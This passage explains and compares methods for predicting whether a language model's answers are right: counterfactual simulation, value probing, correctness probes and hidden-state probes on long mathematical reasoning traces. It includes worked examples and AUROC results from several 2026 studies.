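The second method is a correctness probe, an ordinary linear probe trained to predict whether the model's answer was right, rather than the value of a variable such as S. The score is the probability that the probe assigns to "right".

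Huang and colleagues introduced the other two methods. Both need a causal model, a subspace that DAS has matched to one of the causal model's variables, and a verified set of inputs that the neural network answered correctly.

Counterfactual simulation copies the variable's value from the test run into the runs of *k* verified inputs. It then counts how often the model gives the answer that the causal model predicts:

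score = (1/k) Σ_i [answer to verified input i after the swap = predicted answer]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If the model handled the test input by its usual method, the copied value should work in other contexts too. If it doesn't, the answer probably came from another process, which may be less reliable.

Value probing avoids the swaps. Researchers train a linear classifier on the verified set to read the variable V from its subspace, and use the probability of the most likely value as the score:

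score = max_v P(V = v | h)

If V is either "first" or "second", probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give a score of 0.97, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.55. Huang and colleagues expected low scores for states between two values and for states unlike any in the verified set. But a linear classifier gives higher scores to states farther from its decision boundary, so a state very unlike those in the verified set can still score high.

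### An example with two names

Suppose the test input is "Mary and John were working at the office. John decided to give a pen to", and the model answers "Mary". The causal variable is whether the answer is the first or second name. In the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues found this variable in layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name. Since the model answered "Mary", the variable should hold "first". The table shows what happens when we copy the variable's value from the test input into four verified inputs.

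| Verified input | Usual answer | Predicted answer after the swap | Answer if the copied state carries "first" | Answer if the copied state has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Paul, Anna gives | Paul | Anna | Anna | Paul |
| Sam and Lucy, Lucy gives | Sam | Sam | Sam | Sam |
| Ivan and Rosa, Ivan gives | Rosa | Ivan | Ivan | Rosa |
| Omar and Kate, Kate gives | Omar | Omar | Omar | Omar |
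| **Score** | | | 1 | 0.5 |

The scores only rank answers, so the 0.5 doesn't mean that the answer "Mary" has a 50% chance of being right. A state with no effect gets 0.5 here because two of the four swaps should not change anything.

In this example, the predictions come from the model's own answer. Huang and colleagues say that the variable's value can also come from the test input, but computing it that way requires solving the task, and anyone who can do that can check the answer directly.

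Counterfactual simulation can detect a variable that is weak or disagrees with the model's answer, but because it relies on that answer, it can't detect a variable that clearly holds the wrong value. On (7, 5, 1), for example, the faulty adder stores S = 2 instead of 12 and answers 3. That answer implies that S is 2, so copying S into the verified input (1, 2, 3) should give 2 + 3 = 5, and it does. Every other swap also works as predicted, so the wrong answer gets a perfect score.

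### Results on changed inputs

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. Three were the price, indirect object and RAVEL tasks, with RAVEL limited to naming a city's country. The fourth was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. In the fifth, the model had instructions to pretend it knew nothing about the Harry Potter books, and a user then asked which book a passage came from. An answer was correct if it didn't reveal the book.

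They also changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, creating ten shifted settings. For example, they replaced dollar signs with pound signs, used the names of ancient Chinese poets, or gave exam questions a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". The model's accuracy fell in all ten settings, by 1 to 27 percentage points. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the model.

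The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the five standard tasks and over the ten shifted settings.

| Method | Standard tasks | Shifted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| Correctness probe at the last prompt token | 0.883 | 0.714 |
| Correctness probe at the causal variable | 0.902 | 0.781 |
| Value probing | 0.773 | 0.745 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.904 | 0.862 |

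Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten shifted settings. Its average was 0.862, compared with 0.723 for the best earlier method. Huang and colleagues report this difference as a 13.84% improvement, meaning percentage points. Choosing the best earlier method separately for each setting would have given an average of 0.798, but nobody could have known in advance which to choose.

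The correctness probe at the last prompt token did well on the standard tasks, but its score dropped the most under distribution shift. Moving the probe to the causal variable raised its average under shift from 0.714 to 0.781, so the choice of location helped. Counterfactual simulation uses the same variable and reached 0.862, so testing how the state affects other runs seems to have added information that these probes missed.

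Another experiment shows that relying on confidence alone can be risky, because confidence became less informative as errors became more common. The prompt gave two example cities, each with its country, and then asked for the country of a third city. When both examples were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence had an AUROC of 0.903. When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.932 with the Vietnam examples and 0.931 with the Suriname examples.

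### Where simulation did not help

Another method did better in three of the five standard tasks and in two shifted settings.

| Setting | Counterfactual simulation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, standard | 0.785 | 0.810 (confidence) |
| MMLU, options renamed from A, B, C, D to Alfa, Bravo, Charlie, Delta | 0.765 | 0.784 (correctness probe) |
| Prices, standard | 0.907 | 0.955 (correctness probe) |
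| Harry Potter, standard | 0.919 | 0.940 (correctness probe) |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 (confidence) |

Huang and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to an incomplete causal model. Questions about law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so the causal model's only variable was the position of the chosen option. A language model that gets the algebra wrong can still clearly represent the position of its wrong choice, so the error can go undetected, as in the faulty adder.

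They also found that a higher IIA generally went with better prediction of correctness, except when IIA was close to 1. Some early-layer states had a high IIA, meaning they controlled the answer, but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed them easily even when it went on to answer wrongly.

Counterfactual simulation also takes more compute than confidence, which comes from the run that produces the answer. Simulation has to generate an answer for each of the *k* verified inputs as well. Huang and colleagues didn't run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required.

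The two new methods learn only from correct answers, which helps when errors are rare. But Huang and colleagues chose settings such as the layer by comparing AUROC on validation data, and calculating AUROC requires some wrong answers.

### Predicting whether a verdict on code is right

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied these methods to a harder task. They asked two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether programs were correct, then predicted whether each Yes or No answer was right. The causal variable was the model's verdict.

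When Campos and colleagues trained on one programming language and tested on another, value probing on Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC 0.09 higher than confidence and, on average, 0.04 higher than the best method that didn't use causal variables. The advantage was not consistent on gpt-oss or on a different set of programming problems. They found that the gain came from the subspace and not from the swaps, which required 16 extra runs per program. In the earlier study, swaps had done much better than value probing, so it isn't clear in general whether they are worth the extra computation.

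They also predicted whether the programs themselves were correct. These predictors worked better across different sets of problems, but largely because they detected which problems were hard. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. A predictor can therefore have a high AUROC even if it gives little information about whether a particular answer is right.

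*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a different pattern early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline included the difficulty of the question, hidden states added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Three kinds of failure in long reasoning

Models that reason at length before they answer can fail in more ways. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* studied such failures in two versions of Qwen3, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model made 144,000 attempts at about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. The researchers divided the written reasoning from each attempt, called a trace, into steps of at least 400 tokens.

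To find out when a wrong trace had gone wrong, they restarted the model from various points in it, usually eight times from each point. The share of these restarts that reached the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. They then defined the best reachable value after step *t*:

best reachable value(t) = highest success rate at step t or any later tested step

If this value is at most 0.1 before the reasoning begins, the failure is a capability gap, because the model almost never solves the problem. If it starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or less partway through, the step where it falls ruined the trace. If it stays above 0.1 throughout, the failure is a near miss, and another attempt could succeed even when continuing from the end of the trace. The table shows three invented traces.

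| | Before step 1 | After step 2 | After step 4 | After step 6 | After step 8 | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| Trace 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Ruined at step 6 |
| Trace 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Near miss |

In trace 2, no restart after step 2 succeeds, but some restarts after step 4 do, so step 2 can't have ruined the trace. This is why the definition also covers later steps. The actual mistake might be in step 5, because the researchers tested only every second step after the start.

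At 8B, about 53% of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% had a step that ruined them, and 9% were near misses. Trying again can fix a near miss, restarting from before the bad step can save a ruined trace, and a capability gap probably needs a stronger model.

These labels are uncertain because they come from only eight restarts. One always used the model's most likely tokens, and the other seven were random samples. If each sample had a 20% chance of success, all seven would still fail 21% of the time.

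### What the correctness probe missed

The researchers trained a nonlinear probe, a small transformer with four layers and 15 to 17 million parameters, to predict whether the final answer was right. Its inputs were the hidden states from two middle-to-late layers at each step, and it could combine information from different steps in ways that a linear probe cannot.

On new problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead of about 0.035 was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the classifier, so the hidden states contained some information that the text features missed.

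*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that when models generated answers freely, a text baseline using ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes.

The next table shows how often the transformer probe missed each type of failure. The researchers counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

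| Type of failure | Missed at 4B (%) | Missed at 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| Ruined by a single step | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Near miss | 49.0 | 46.6 |

These miss rates partly reflect the 50% cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe gives most traces a high score, and a wrong trace can score well below average and still be above 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers. But the cutoff alone doesn't explain why the probe missed ruined traces more often than near misses. For the 8B model, a gap of 12.5 points remained after the researchers controlled for trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success.

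A second probe, trained partly on the success rates from the restarts, ranked the two types in the opposite order from the same hidden states, so the gap doesn't mean that the hidden states make ruined traces look more correct. The researchers changed several parts of the training at once, so they couldn't tell which change reversed the order.

### Finding the step that ruined a trace

Steps that ruin a trace usually come late, about 70% of the way through at 4B and 75% at 8B. The researchers therefore compared their probes with a rule that uses only the trace's length. For a trace of L steps, it predicts:

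step = round(f × (L − 1))

*f* comes from other traces. With *f* = 0.75 and 21 steps, the rule always picks step 15. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled step.

For the 4B model, a transformer probe trained to find the step was correct on 46.3% of 2,289 new traces, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was correct on 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

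The hidden states may still contain information about the step. Averaging the predictions of five 4B probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one version of the experiment, but the gain in the other was too small to be clear. The labels were also noisy, and the researchers found they had often read hidden states from earlier tokens than intended. For about half of the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step.

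### Why the two approaches may differ

Counterfactual simulation predicted errors well on changed inputs, while the Qwen3 probe predicted them barely better than the text did and could not find the wrong step. A likely reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues mostly used short tasks with a known intermediate variable. In the indirect object task, for example, the answer depends on the position of one name, and researchers can check whether the model's representation of that position works as usual.

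A long mathematical trace may contain dozens of intermediate results, which differ from problem to problem. The correctness probe has only one label for the whole trace, so it has to learn what an algebra mistake, a missed case and a wrong assumption have in common. These mistakes may not share a simple pattern in the hidden states, even if each kind has a detectable pattern of its own.

The results on MMLU and code fit this explanation. In both, the only causal variable was the model's choice or verdict, not the reasoning behind it, and using it gave a small or inconsistent benefit. On standard MMLU questions, the best AUROC was 0.81, the same as for the Qwen3 probe.

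This explanation is an interpretation, because no experiment has compared the two approaches directly. The studies used different models and kinds of probe, and only Huang and colleagues deliberately changed the format of the test inputs. A test could use long additions with written working, where the digits and carries are known at every step. If counterfactual simulation on those variables found errors that a general correctness probe missed in the same traces, the advantage would come from knowing the variables. If both methods did equally badly, the length of the reasoning would be a more likely cause.
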